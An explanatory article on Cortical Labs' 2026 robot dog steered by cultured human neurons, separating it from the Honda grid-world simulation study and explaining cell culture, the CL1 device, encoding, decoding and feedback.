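# The robot dog steered by lab-grown human brain cells

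## What did the robot dog do, and what does a newcomer need to know?

In October 2026 Cortical Labs, a biotechnology company in Melbourne, Australia, showed living human neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain, steering a four-legged robot to a target. The company had grown the neurons in a laboratory, on a chip fitted with electrodes. Software translated the neurons' electrical activity into the robot's movements. The neurons received electrical signals in return, and this feedback loop brought the robot to its target. The robot's only task was to reach that target on a simple map.

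McRae (2026) covered the robot dog for the technology magazine New Atlas on 20 October, in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*. Nield (2026) gave a fuller account on the news site ScienceAlert on 31 October, in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*. Cortical Labs had earlier connected neurons to the computer games Pong and Doom, and the robot applied the same idea to a physical machine. WATTBA's *Gekweekte menselijke zenuwcellen op een chip sturen een robothond naar een doel* (2026), a Dutch report, mentions an earlier robot dog that a Californian team steered with lab-grown brain tissue in 2025.

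Brett Kagan, who speaks for Cortical Labs in most of the coverage, called the robot "a simple demonstration" that "helps make the opportunity tangible". Kagan is co-founder and chief executive according to Nield and the tags on Thompson (2026), *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI*, but chief scientist in WATTBA. The title of chief scientist is probably out of date, since the company's staff page still listed Kagan as chief scientific officer in January 2026, with Hon Weng Chong as founder and chief executive.

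### Neurons, spikes and the closed loop

Neurons signal to each other with electrical pulses that each last about a thousandth of a second. A nearby electrode can detect a pulse as a small jump in voltage, and researchers call the detected pulse a spike. Neurons produce spikes when stimulated, but also spontaneously, without any input. The connections between neurons change with use. This property, called plasticity, makes it reasonable to ask whether neurons outside a body can learn a task.

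A culture is a living layer of neurons in a dish or on a chip. Cortical Labs grows its neurons rather than taking them from a brain. It starts with induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult body cells that scientists have reset so they can grow into other cell types. The resulting neurons resemble those of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, but they lie in a thin sheet without a brain's anatomy. Headlines about "lab-grown brains" are misleading here. The phrase fits organoids slightly better, which are three-dimensional balls of lab-grown tissue, a few millimetres across, that other groups use.

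The chip under the culture carries an electrode array, a set of small electrodes that deliver pulses of current to the cells and record the voltages the cells produce. In Cortical Labs' research with Honda, each array had sixty electrodes, and the larger cultures started with about 200,000 neurons. That is more than 3,000 neurons for every electrode, so the electrodes record only a rough sample of the culture's activity. Cortical Labs sells a device, the CL1, that houses one culture on such an array, keeps it alive and links it to software.

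A closed loop, in which the cells' output changes the input they get next, is what lets a culture on a chip steer. Suppose the software sends pulses that stand for "the target is to the left". The culture responds with a pattern of spikes, which the software reads as a command, say a left turn, and carries out. The target is now straight ahead, so the software sends different pulses. In an open loop, the pulses would follow a fixed schedule, so the cells' activity could not affect the input they get.

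Cortical Labs adds a second kind of signal to the loop, feedback that depends on how well the last move turned out. In the company's earlier work, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, a right move brought structured, predictable stimulation and a wrong one brought random noise. Kagan says the cells have to learn to avoid input they cannot predict, because that is the only way to make their surroundings predictable.

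A closed loop can work without learning. A thermostat is a closed loop, and its performance doesn't improve with use. When a robot reaches a target with living neurons in the loop, the cells may have learned the task, they may have responded to the pulses in a fixed way that happened to suit it, or the software on either side of them may account for much of the result. Telling these explanations apart takes repeated runs and controls.

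### What is known about the robot

No such measurements seem to be public for the robot. Cortical Labs gave the press photographs and statements but appears to have published no technical description. On 22 October, the company's home page described the CL1 and the Pong experiment but did not mention a robot. Neither Nield nor WATTBA gives the robot's make or model, the number of runs or the success rate. They also don't give the size of the map, how long the robot took, or how the software presented the target's position to the cells.

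The number of runs and the success rate matter most. On a small map, a robot that turns and walks at random will sometimes reach the target, and a film of one arrival looks the same whether it was the only success in twenty attempts or one of twenty successes in a row. The experimenters could settle much of this with a control, for instance by driving the robot with recorded spikes from a culture that had no information about the target and counting how often it still arrived. The researchers used a baseline of this kind in the simulation study, but no equivalent has appeared for the robot.

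It is also slightly unclear where the cells were. Nield writes that the scientists "fitted out" the robot with neurons and refers to "the attached robot", which suggests a chip on the robot's back. According to Coirault (2026), in *Des scientifiques ont connecté des neurones humains à un chien robot*, the neurons sat in a housing a few metres away from it. Coirault's version is the more specific of the two and also the more plausible. Neurons need warmth, the right mixture of gases and regular changes of the liquid that feeds them, all of which are easier to supply on a bench than on a walking machine. The housing was presumably a CL1, though the reports do not settle this. (The picture at the top of WATTBA's article, with a robot dog in front and a dish on a laboratory table behind, is no help, since its caption labels it as AI-generated.)

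If the cells were not on the robot, commands must have reached it over a cable or a radio link, so it was in effect under remote control. That would not reduce the cells' part in the steering, but the setup would be quite different from the "robot dog with a human brain" that a reader might picture from the headlines.

### Who did the walking?

The neurons influenced where the robot went, but they almost certainly did not move its legs. Four-legged robots sold today come with a built-in controller that handles balance and gait by reading the joint angles and the tilt of the body and adjusting the motors many times a second. An operator or another program only needs to send commands such as "forward" or "turn left". Cortical Labs has not published a description of its robot's controller, so this division of labour is an inference, but three things support it.

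Explaining the purpose to ScienceAlert, Kagan said that robots have become very good at physical control but still struggle with "higher order control", meaning determining where and when to act. This describes a system in which the cells supply the direction and the machine does the walking. The French reports support this reading. Coirault writes that the neurons give the robot its direction of travel, and Adrien (2026), in *Un chien robot guidé par des neurones humains vivants*, writes cautiously that the cells take part in the choice of the robot's movements.

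The third is speed. In the simulation study, *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) used the cells to select one of three moves: forward, left turn or right turn. With the settings that worked best, the software took two to four seconds to obtain a move from the culture, then twice as long to deliver feedback. A robot that corrected its balance only once every six to twelve seconds would fall over. The robot may have used a faster interface than the simulation, but the interface would have had to be hundreds of times faster for the cells to keep the robot upright.

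Coirault also describes the robot as having no AI model of its own, which is hard to check without the robot's name. Manufacturers and researchers now often use machine learning to produce the software that makes such robots walk, and a robot can have this software without a program that plans its route. It is safer to take Coirault's description to mean only that no AI model picked the direction.

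### The separate study with Honda

Most of the numbers in the press coverage come from the study by Zhou and colleagues, not from the robot. The study was a collaboration between Cortical Labs and Honda Research Institute Europe, the Japanese carmaker's research centre in Germany. The experiment took place entirely in a grid-world, a simulated board of squares on which an agent moves one action at a time. The board was six squares by six, with a barrier around it. The agent had to find "food" that appeared at a random position. A signal, which the study calls odor, showed whether the food was ahead, to the left, or either to the right or behind.

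Zhou and colleagues wanted to find out how best to send information to the cells. Pulses can vary in strength, length, frequency and timing, and earlier experimenters had mostly chosen these settings by experience and guesswork. Zhou's team tested 1,296 combinations on 26 cultures, over about 4,000 hours of interaction, and identified twelve with which the cultures consistently improved. They then compared the cultures with a Deep Q-Network (DQN), a standard AI program that learns by trial and reward. The cultures scored higher when both had the same number of moves to learn from. The paper contains no experiment with a robot and mentions robotic control only as a possible future use.

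Of the statements that accompanied the news, only Kagan's concern the robot dog. Daniel Tanneberg, a senior scientist at the Honda institute and a co-author of the study, spoke to ScienceAlert about "this research collaboration" and about the potential of living cells for energy efficiency, robustness and adaptation, which researchers can "now begin to explore and evaluate". Johnson Zhou of Cortical Labs, the study's first author, spoke of a framework for testing how to communicate with cells and train them. Nothing in the coverage shows that Honda had a part in the robot dog.

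Nield keeps the two projects apart in the body of the article and introduces the Honda work as a similar demonstration inside a virtual system. But the line that ScienceAlert attached to the article for sharing on social media, "Neurons could beat AI for robot control," combines the robot from one project with the AI comparison from the other. Nobody has reported a contest between neurons and AI at controlling a robot. The neurons competed against one type of program on a simulated board of 36 squares, and WATTBA reports the researchers' caution that the result holds for this one task and does not show that cultured neurons beat AI in general.

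Two other pieces of news from the same weeks added to the confusion. The braille work in the New Atlas headline came from a different group, at the University of Bristol, which used organoids and reported up to 83% accuracy in recognising characters by touch. At the end of October, Cortical Labs also presented HIVE, a system of fifteen linked CL1 machines. HIVE also had to guide an agent across a grid, and the company also compared it with a DQN.

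### Has anyone reviewed the work?

Zhou and colleagues posted their study in May 2026 on arXiv, a public repository where researchers share papers without waiting for peer review. They posted a revised version on 2 October, with a footer naming NeurIPS 2026, one of the largest AI research conferences. News coverage began less than three weeks later.

Nield and WATTBA both report that the study still awaits peer review. They also report that the authors have already presented it at NeurIPS, but they could not have done so by October. According to the dates published by NeurIPS, the Sydney meeting opens on 6 December 2026, with the main conference there from 8 to 10 December, and the parallel meetings in Atlanta and Paris open on 9 December.

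The first claim is doubtful as well. Stony Brook University's *NeurIPS 2026* describes NeurIPS as a venue for "refereed papers", meaning that other researchers assess a paper before the conference accepts it. MyHuiban's *Conference Information*, a listing of academic conferences, gives 4 May as the submission deadline and 24 September as the date authors learned the outcome. The paper's first version appeared in May, and a revision with the conference's name on it followed eight days after the decisions, which fits the usual course of an accepted paper. The most likely explanation for the press reports is that journalists saw the paper on arXiv, where most papers are unreviewed, and assumed this one was too.

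It is unclear whether the paper was accepted by the main NeurIPS conference or by one of its workshops, because the news reports mention only the conference. Stony Brook University describes the workshops as a less formal setting, and their review is usually lighter than the main conference's. Outside researchers will also want the data and code, which Zhou and colleagues say they will release soon. Under either track, the referees assessed the simulation study, and the robot demonstration seems to have no paper to review.

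## How are human brain cells grown and kept alive on a chip?

Cortical Labs has not published how it prepared the cells that steered the robot. The closest available description is in the appendix to the simulation study, where Zhou and colleagues describe how they grew their 26 cultures and give the concentrations of most ingredients. Cortical Labs probably prepared the robot's cells the same way, though nobody has confirmed it.

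### From a donor to a frozen vial

The cells begin as blood or skin from a consenting adult. Laboratory staff isolate certain cells from the sample and reset them to induced pluripotent stem cells. Because these cells keep dividing, one donation gives "an indefinite supply of neural cells", Kagan told Scientific American.

Researchers used to take most of their neurons from embryonic rodents. In *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro*, Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) object to this method because it kills animals, the cultures typically last only weeks, and rodent neurons have different properties from human ones.

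Biologists turn stem cells into neurons by imitating an embryo, where chemical signals determine what tissue a cell becomes. Zhou's team made cortical neurons by blocking some of these signals. The first step, dual-SMAD inhibition, blocks two signalling pathways that would otherwise lead the cells towards other tissues. The cells instead become early nervous tissue, which forms small rosettes in a dish. These are a flat counterpart of the tube that grows into an embryo's brain and spinal cord. The team also blocked a signal called WNT, because blocking it favours the development of cells from the front of the brain, where the cortex forms. Later they blocked another signal, MEK, probably to make the cells stop dividing and mature. They used a separate procedure to make three kinds of hippocampal neurons, which correspond to the dentate gyrus, CA3 and CA1 regions of the hippocampus.

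Biologists can produce neurons more quickly by forcing stem cells to switch on a gene such as NGN2, which makes them develop directly into neurons. Almost all the resulting cells are of one type, which Kagan and colleagues consider a weakness because a network's activity arises from interactions between different types of cell. The slower method produces a mixture of types, including some cells that are not neurons.

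Zhou's team froze the cortical cells on day 30 and the hippocampal cells on day 40, and stored them in liquid nitrogen. Freezing lets staff grow the neurons well before the experiments and prepare many chips from one stock. At the team's concentration of three million cells per millilitre, one millilitre would supply one cell type for about 30 chips if none were lost. On the day of use, the team thawed the vials quickly at body temperature and added trypan blue, a dye that stains only dead cells. They used only batches in which more than 90% of the cells had survived.

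### From the vial to a working culture

On a bare chip, neurons tend to clump and drift off, and an electrode can detect a spike only from a fraction of a millimetre away. The team therefore coated each 60-electrode chip twice. The first coat, poly-L-ornithine, is positively charged, so the cells' negatively charged outer membranes cling to it. The second is laminin, a protein that surrounds cells in the body. Neurons grip it and extend their branches along it.

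Some chips then received astrocytes, star-shaped cells that help to feed the brain's neurons, clear away used chemical messengers and help connections form. The team seeded 70,000 of them per chip and gave them up to three days to grow into a continuous layer before adding the neurons on top. The appendix lists them as primary human cortical astrocytes from a commercial supplier, where "primary" means that they were isolated from human tissue rather than grown from stem cells. Some cultures therefore contain cells from a human brain, although the neurons do not come from one, so the usual statement that nothing in the dish comes from a brain is not true of every culture.

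On chips without astrocytes, the team placed a ring of silicone rubber around the electrodes to keep the neurons where they were needed.

For a mixed culture, the team placed 100,000 cortical and 100,000 hippocampal neurons in five microlitres of liquid, a drop about two millimetres across. They waited an hour for the cells to settle before adding another millilitre. After a week, they treated the culture for one day with AraC, a drug that stops cells from multiplying. Mature neurons no longer divide, so the drug mostly affects leftover cells that would otherwise overgrow the neurons.

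From then on the culture lived in a nutrient medium, a liquid that replaces blood and the fluid around the brain. Its base, BrainPhys, supplies salts and sugar in proportions that suit electrically active neurons. The team added a general survival supplement, a stable form of the amino acid glutamine, and vitamin C. They also added antibiotics, because a dish has no immune system. BDNF, a growth factor that the brain makes naturally, and a compound that imitates one of the cell's internal signals help the neurons mature. The incubator stayed at 37°C with 5% carbon dioxide, which keeps the medium's acidity steady. Staff replaced half the liquid three times a week.

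The team waited 60 days after seeding before testing anything. Young neurons on a chip have few connections, produce only scattered spikes, and take weeks to form a network. Excluding time in the freezer, the cortical neurons were about 90 days into their development when they were first used for navigation, and the hippocampal neurons about 100. The team also stained cultures for marker proteins to confirm that cortical and hippocampal neurons were present.

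The team tested 26 cultures in two rounds. In the first, they used seven mixed cultures in silicone rings and nine mixed cultures on astrocytes. In the second, which produced the study's main results, they used ten cultures whose only neurons were cortical, some with astrocytes and some without. The first round can't show whether astrocytes improve performance, because a pump changed the medium for the nine cultures with astrocytes, while staff changed it by hand for the other seven.

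### The CL1

Laboratories ordinarily keep a culture alive in an incubator, away from the recording electronics, but the CL1 combines the two. *CL1 Biocomputer* (2025), a project page by D+I, the firm that helped Cortical Labs engineer the machine, describes a transparent case the size of a shoebox. The chip sits in a heated holder with a single lock, and 61 spring-loaded pins press against it to make the electrical contacts. Tubes connect the dish to pumps, filters and a chamber that mixes the gases. Kagan called this circuit "a life support system for the cells" when speaking to New Atlas, as quoted in Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available*.

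The CL1 samples the voltage 25,000 times a second, according to *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field from the Dresden University of Technology. That gives about 25 readings during a single spike, enough to distinguish it from background noise.

The Dresden survey gives the number of electrodes as 59, Zhou and colleagues give 60, and a later paper from the Dresden group gives 64, of which 60 are usable. All three may describe the same chip. A common design is an eight-by-eight grid without the four corners, which leaves 60 electrodes. One of these often serves as a reference against which the machine measures the others.

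It is unclear how well the CL1 can keep its cells alive without human help. Cortical Labs calls it self-contained, with all life support on board, but in the simulation study only the nine cultures with the pump had their medium changed automatically. For the other 17, including all ten in the second round, the team used the CL1 as a small incubator and changed the medium by hand every day. They chose between the two methods according to how active the cultures were.

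The company's data centre also appears to need daily attention. Chong said that staff remove the fluid every 24 hours, as reported by Landymore, in *Staff at New Data Center Powered by Human Brain Cells*. Cells use up the oxygen and glucose in it. (The term "cerebrospinal fluid" in the article's full headline is misleading if the data centre uses anything like the study's medium, which is a manufactured mixture and comes from nobody's spine.)

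Cortical Labs states that a CL1 can keep neurons alive for up to six months. Chong said in Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells* (March 2026) that the company had kept cells alive for 500 days "with no issues", but had to replace the machines' tubing every five to six months. The six-month limit may therefore be due as much to the tubing as to the neurons. It is also unclear whether the six months include the 60 days the neurons take to mature. If they do, a culture has about four months of working life.

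### Buying one, or renting one from afar

A CL1 costs about $35,000, or $20,000 each when bought as a rack of 30, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026). A buyer also needs a laboratory that can grow neurons and people who know how, which adds to the expense.

Cortical Labs addresses that problem with Cortical Cloud, a service that rents customers time on machines the company keeps running. TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells* gave the price in 2025 as $300 a week. Cortical Labs' *Cortical Cloud* advertises access from an ordinary web browser. The customer writes a program in Python, a common programming language, to specify which electrodes deliver pulses and when. The CL1 sends back a list of spikes, each with its electrode number and time. The machine's operating system, biOS, handles the exchange.

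By March 2026 the company had 120 units in Melbourne, each drawing about 30 watts. In August a rack of 20 more opened at the National University of Singapore, where university staff grow the cells.

Researchers in Dresden, Germany, rented one culture in Melbourne to sort images of handwritten digits (Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*). A session of 1,000 images took about three hours, and the culture then rested for three hours. Zhou's team also worked through Cortical Cloud. Their server sent the same settings to several CL1s at once and combined the scores, so that one unusual culture would not decide the result.

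A customer could attach a robot in much the same way, since Cortical Labs advertises connections for cameras, USB devices and actuators (the motors and other parts that make a machine move).

### How many neurons are there?

Published figures for the number of cells on a single CL1 range from 200,000 to 8 million. The lowest is the best supported, because Zhou's team measured out the 200,000 neurons for a mixed culture themselves. Information Age, which interviewed Chong for its article, also gives around 200,000 per device.

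The cultures that Zhou and colleagues compared with AI software may have started with fewer neurons than that, because the team left out the hippocampal cells. Unless the team added more cortical cells to compensate, which the appendix does not mention, these cortical-only cultures started with 100,000 neurons, or fewer than 1,700 per electrode. The number alive on the day of a test was probably lower still, since some neurons die after thawing and the survivors do not multiply.

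The press more often gives the figure of 800,000 neurons. TechRadar reports it, as do Schottlender and colleagues in the digit-sorting paper, who used the machine remotely and presumably took the number from the company. Scientific American says each unit "can house" about 800,000 neurons, which would make the figure a capacity rather than a count. TechSpot gives the same number for the culture that played Pong in 2022, so it may have been carried over from that experiment to the new machine. Cortical Labs may also seed different numbers of cells for different purposes. The 800,000 is best read as an upper figure, with 100,000 to 200,000 for the cultures in the simulation study.

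The 8 million figure comes from a table in the Dresden group's survey. It is exactly ten times the number the group published three months later, and is most likely an error in the exponent.

No count exists of the neurons that steer the robot. Some reports add together the neurons in separate machines. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* multiplies 800,000 by the 20 units in the Singapore rack to get 16 million neurons, about as many as in a frog's brain, but these neurons are in 20 separate dishes with no nerve fibres connecting them.

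### What a flat culture lacks

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 430,000 times as many as a mixed culture, but the more important difference is how the neurons are connected. A fruit fly's brain has only about 140,000 neurons, fewer than a mixed culture, yet a fly can find food, court a mate and land on a ceiling. It can do so because its neurons are connected in a particular way, which evolution has shaped and each fly's development reproduces.

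Neurons in a flat culture are not arranged as they are in a brain. The cortex has layers, six in most areas, each with characteristic types of cell and connections, and its regions specialise in functions such as sight, touch and movement. In a culture, thawing and seeding leave the cells in random positions, and they connect to whichever neighbours they reach. In the hippocampus, signals pass from the dentate gyrus to CA3 and then to CA1, a sequence that is important for forming memories. The mixed cultures contain all three kinds of hippocampal neuron, but they are scattered among cortical cells, without that sequence.

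A culture has no senses. The only information it gets about its task is electrical pulses from the electrodes, so a programmer has to choose which pattern of stimulation will stand for "left" or "food". It also has no muscles, and no body that could make an outcome matter through hunger or injury. Because it has no blood vessels, oxygen and sugar have to seep in from the medium, which works well for a sheet a few cells thick.

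Biologists grow an organoid from the same kind of stem cells as a flat culture, but let the cells multiply and organise themselves in three dimensions, as they would in an embryo. The organoid can develop some of the layered structure of a real brain region, and more complex electrical activity than an unstructured flat culture. Researchers can also fuse organoids of different regions into an "assembloid". But blood supply is a much greater problem for organoids than for flat cultures, because the cells in the middle of a large organoid run short of oxygen, which limits its size. An organoid also touches a flat chip only on its underside. FinalSpark, a Swiss company that rents out organoids over the internet, has eight electrodes for each one, and its organoids last between two and twelve weeks, according to the Dresden survey.

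A flat culture lacks the brain's anatomy, but nearly all its neurons lie close to the chip's surface, and many lie close to an electrode. This makes it a sensible choice for an experiment on how to send signals in and read them out.

The companies and their partners have themselves not always kept the distinction between organoids and flat cultures clear. NUS Medicine (2026), the medical school that hosts the Singapore rack, refers to "brain-like organoids" in its announcement, and Electronics Online's *Cortical Labs launches biological data centre in Melbourne* calls the Melbourne cultures organoids. The CL1 may be able to hold either kind, since the Dresden survey lists both two- and three-dimensional cultures for it, but the cultures that navigated the simulated grid were flat.

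## How do electrical pulses become steps towards a target?

Cortical Labs has not published how its software turned the robot's target into pulses, or the neurons' spikes into movements. But Zhou and colleagues published such a scheme for their simulation in enough detail to follow one step from the food's position to the agent's move and back to the cells.

### The loop as a formula

Zhou's team writes one pass through the loop as

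y = d(b(e(x)))

where x is the information about the task, e is encoding, b is the living culture, d is decoding and y is the action. The formula works from the inside outwards, so encoding comes first and decoding last. The pattern of pulses is a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each electrode and a column for each moment, in which a one means a pulse. The detected spikes fill a second table of the same kind.

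Both pieces of software, e and d, stay fixed during a trial, which tests one group of settings and can contain several episodes. Only b, the culture, can change, as activity alters the connections between its neurons. If the agent moves better in the last episode than in the first, the cause must be in the culture. But the improvement may not be learning, because the activity of cultured neurons also drifts by itself. The team's equations for b allow for both spontaneous change and change caused by feedback.

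Other experimenters with the same machine have used software that learns, such as the decoder in the Doom demonstration, an AI program that adjusted itself during training. Sean Cole, the independent researcher behind the code, warned in its documentation that this decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head" (Buntz, 2026, *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*). A policy head is the part of an AI program that chooses the action, so the software could learn to play Doom by itself, without relying on the cells. Cole added settings that let other people test whether the neurons contributed anything.

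Schottlender and colleagues took an intermediate approach when they used a CL1 to sort handwritten digits. They trained a decoder on the culture's responses to known images, then froze it before giving the cells any feedback. The decoder in the navigation study only counts spikes, so it is simpler than either of these.

### Encoding: from a direction to a frequency

The simulated food gives off an odour with strength proportional to exp(−λr), where r is the distance from the food and λ sets how quickly the odour fades with distance. At each step, the software finds the direction of the strongest odour and encodes it as −1 for left, 0 for straight ahead, or +1 for right or behind.

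Right and behind can share a number because turning right works for both. If the food is directly behind the agent, a right turn puts it on the agent's right, where the reading is still +1, and a second right turn puts it straight ahead. The reading does not include the distance to the food or the position of the barrier. An agent that always followed the reading correctly would not need to know about the barrier, because the food is always inside it.

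The software then converts the number into a pulse frequency, a method called rate encoding:

F(x) = Fmin + (Fmax − Fmin) × (x − xmin) / (xmax − xmin)

Here xmin is −1 and xmax is +1, so the fraction at the end is 0, ½ or 1. The experimenters choose Fmin and Fmax, the lowest and highest frequencies. One of the best combinations was an Fmin of 4 hertz (pulses per second), an Fmax of 40 hertz and two seconds of pulses on each step.

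| Reading | Where the food is | Frequency | Pulses in 2 seconds | Correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | left | 4 Hz | 8 | turn left |
| 0 | ahead | 22 Hz | 44 | forward |
| +1 | right or behind | 40 Hz | 80 | turn right |

All the encoding electrodes deliver the same pulses at the same moments, so only the pulse rate distinguishes "left" from "right". Each pulse has a negative phase followed by an equal positive one, which avoids a build-up of charge that could damage the cells or the electrode. The best settings used a current of 2.5 microamperes and a pulse width of 40 or 80 millionths of a second.

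The frequencies are evenly spaced in hertz, but their effects on the cells may not be. The frequency for "ahead" is more than five times that for "left", while the frequency for "right" is less than twice that for "ahead". The culture may therefore distinguish "right" from "ahead" less easily than "ahead" from "left".

Zhou's team searched widely for good frequencies but used only rate encoding. Schottlender and colleagues compared it with other codes in a simple task, telling a handwritten 0 from a 1, where chance accuracy is 50%. The best closed-loop session with rate encoding reached 63% accuracy. The best session with short bursts, in which the gaps between pulses carried the information, reached 95.6%. The comparison favours the bursts because their best result came from 55 sessions, while rate encoding had only ten, all on a single culture. Even so, a difference of more than 30 points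 suggests that the navigation study may not have used the best kind of code.

### Decoding: from spikes to a move

While the pulses arrive, the CL1 detects spikes in three other regions of the chip, one each for moving forward, turning left and turning right. The software counts the spikes in each region, compares each count with the region's usual activity, and carries out the move whose region shows the largest relative increase.

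Without the comparison, a region with more cells, or livelier ones, would win nearly every time. The software takes the usual level from spontaneous activity over the equivalent of 60 steps immediately before each episode. At two seconds a step, that makes two minutes, exactly the length of the rest between episodes, so it presumably records the level then. (At the slower of the best settings, 60 steps would last four minutes and would not fit into the rest, so the arrangement there must have been different.)

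The decoder therefore applies a fixed rule to a baseline that can change. If the culture's spontaneous activity shifts between two episodes, the same response to the same signal can produce a different move. The shift still comes from the cells, so it doesn't undermine the argument that changes in behaviour are biological. But it is another way behaviour could change without the cells having learned anything about the signal.

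The position of the regions also matters. In the first round of tests, the encoding electrodes were on one side of the chip and the decoding electrodes on the other. The team found this limiting because neurons did not cover the chip evenly, so for the second round they moved the encoding region to the centre and placed the three decoding regions around it at equal distances. Activity that spread outwards from the centre would reach all three about equally, whatever the frequency. To steer well, the culture has to respond to 4 Hz mostly in the left-turn region, to 22 Hz in the forward region and to 40 Hz in the right-turn region.

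Zhou and colleagues argue that only a reorganisation inside the culture can create this match. The argument is convincing for a perfectly even culture, but in a real one the cells lie at random, and one region may happen to respond best to fast pulses from the start. The team's measure of success, which they call agreement, helps to tell luck from learning. It is the share of steps on which the decoded move is correct for the reading, with one in three expected by chance. A lucky arrangement should give high agreement in the first episode, whereas learning should make agreement rise from one episode to the next.

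### One step, worked through

If the food is three squares straight ahead, the sensor reads 0 and the encoding electrodes deliver 22 pulses a second. Zhou's team measures time in ticks of half a second. Each step lasts four ticks, so the pulses continue for two seconds.

The decoder now has three totals. The following counts are invented, but the calculation is the published one, assuming the software compares totals by dividing.

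| Region | Spikes in this step | Usual number | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 120 | 100 | 1.20 |
| Forward | 90 | 60 | 1.50 |
| Turn right | 200 | 180 | 1.11 |

The right-turn region produced the most spikes, but the forward region rose furthest above its usual level, so the agent moves forward.

The software then calculates a reward. Reaching the food gives +2 and hitting the barrier gives −0.2. For any other move, the reward is the relative change in the odour. The agent is now two squares from the food instead of three, so the odour has grown by the fraction exp(λ) − 1, which is positive however quickly the odour fades with distance. A positive reward triggers ordered feedback, which lasts four seconds in this case, twice as long as the encoding.

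Each step takes about six seconds, and the cells receive feedback for two thirds of that time. An episode of 30 steps lasts about three minutes, and five episodes with two-minute rests between them take 23 minutes. At one tick a second, the other tick rate among the best settings, a step takes 12 seconds and an episode six minutes.

### Feedback: order or noise

After a positive reward, the chip delivers five bursts spread over the feedback period. Each burst lasts 80 milliseconds at 100 Hz, so it contains eight pulses, for a total of 40. After a reward of zero or less, the chip delivers random stimulation. Each electrode has a one-in-three chance of being active, and the gaps between pulses vary irregularly within a range equivalent to 3 to 25 Hz.

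The signal sent to the cells doesn't reflect the size of the reward. Finding the food is worth +2 in the score, but the cells get the same five bursts as they do for moving one square closer. They also get the same noise for a collision as for a step in the wrong direction.

The software sends feedback to the decoding regions as well as the encoding region, apparently to all three at once, so the feedback doesn't single out the region that produced the successful move. The culture can connect the bursts with that move only if some trace of its recent activity remains when the bursts arrive.

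Feedback uses the same current and pulse width as encoding, so a current that Zhou's team found to work well may have made the signal clearer, the feedback more effective, or both. The team acknowledges this overlap as a limitation.

### Does a correct turn earn anything?

Under the reward rule, a turn on the spot can't earn a reward if the odour depends only on distance. A move from distance r to distance r′ changes the odour by the fraction exp(−λ(r′ − r)) − 1. A turn leaves the agent on the same square, so the change is zero, which counts as a failure. An agent that correctly turns left towards food would therefore get four seconds of noise, just as it would for turning right or walking into the barrier.

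| Outcome of the step | Reward | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the food | +2 | ordered |
| Moves closer | above zero | ordered |
| Moves further away | below zero | random |
| Turns on the spot, either way | zero, if odour depends only on distance | random |
| Hits the barrier | −0.2 | random |

Sometimes the feedback would favour the wrong move. If food lies three squares to the left and one square ahead, the odour is strongest on the left, so the sensor reads −1 and the correct move is a left turn, which brings noise. A step forward counts as an error in the agreement score, but it brings ordered bursts because it shortens the straight-line distance from about 3.16 squares to 3.

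A culture could still find food under such a rule just by linking the 22 Hz signal with moving forward and varying its response to the other two signals until the food happened to be ahead. Many bacteria navigate similarly, swimming straight while the concentration of food rises and otherwise tumbling into a new random direction.

Zhou and colleagues report that the cultures improved mainly by moving forward at the right moments. They also re-decoded the recordings from the top-scoring 1% of settings after shuffling which movement each region stood for. When they swapped only left and right, agreement still rose by 2.2 percentage points per episode, compared with 3.3 under the original assignment, so most of the improvement did not depend on telling left from right. Agreement fell in every shuffle that assigned "forward" to a different region.

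Turning seems to have played some part, though. In the fifth episode, agreement was 53% under the true assignment and 41% with left and right swapped, so the cultures turned the correct way more often than the wrong way. A correct turn often leads to a forward move that brings ordered bursts, and the cells may connect the turn with the bursts, although about six seconds pass before the first one. A DQN can credit an earlier move for a later reward, but nobody has shown that these cultures can do so over such a gap. Selection may also have contributed, since these were the highest-scoring settings and lucky turns raise the score.

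However, an example in the study's appendix suggests that turns may earn a reward after all. It shows a 40 Hz signal followed by ordered feedback. In the tested settings, only a reading of +1 produces 40 Hz, and the correct move for that reading is a right turn. If the culture did turn right, the turn was rewarded. This could happen if the software measured the odour at the agent's nose, one square ahead, so that turning towards the food made the odour stronger. But the agent may equally have stepped forward towards food that was ahead and to the right, or the example may be only a sketch.

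Correct turns probably triggered random pulses. The team's code should settle this quickly once it is public. If the inference is right, a simple change such as rewarding any turn that brings the food straight ahead might help the cells.

### Why should noise teach a cell anything?

The feedback can't rely on neurons in a dish wanting food that exists only in software. Zhou's team adapted its feedback from Cortical Labs' 2022 Pong experiment. Karl Friston, a British neuroscientist, co-authored that study, and the company usually explains the feedback using his free energy principle.

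According to Friston, living things survive by keeping themselves within a limited range of familiar states, which requires them to keep surprise low. Surprise here means −log p(o), where o is a sensory input and p(o) is the probability that the organism's internal model assigns to it. An input with a probability of 1 has a surprise of zero, and surprise rises as the probability falls. Since an organism can't usually calculate surprise directly, Friston proposes that it reduces a related quantity, free energy, which is never smaller than surprise. It can do this by improving its model or by acting to make the input easier to predict.

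Learning cannot remove the surprise of random feedback. Each electrode has a one-in-three chance of being active, and even a perfect model could not predict which ones would be. That leaves an average surprise of about 0.92 bits per electrode (a fair coin toss has 1 bit), before counting the irregular timing. Ordered bursts are always the same, so a model that has learned them can predict them almost completely. So the agent can reduce surprise further only by acting in ways that produce ordered bursts, which the software delivers when the agent approaches the food.

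The account doesn't require the cells to understand any of this. Noise may disrupt the pattern of activity that preceded it, while ordered bursts leave the pattern intact. Patterns that lead to ordered bursts would then outlast those that lead to noise. Kagan gave Scientific American the example of a person reaching for a drink can that sometimes turns into a chicken and sometimes into a firework, and said nobody could live in such a world.

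Other explanations predict much the same behaviour as the principle does. This is a more serious problem here than critics' common objection that an organism which only avoided surprise would find a dark room and stay there. That objection has less force in this experiment because every step ends in feedback, which the culture cannot escape.

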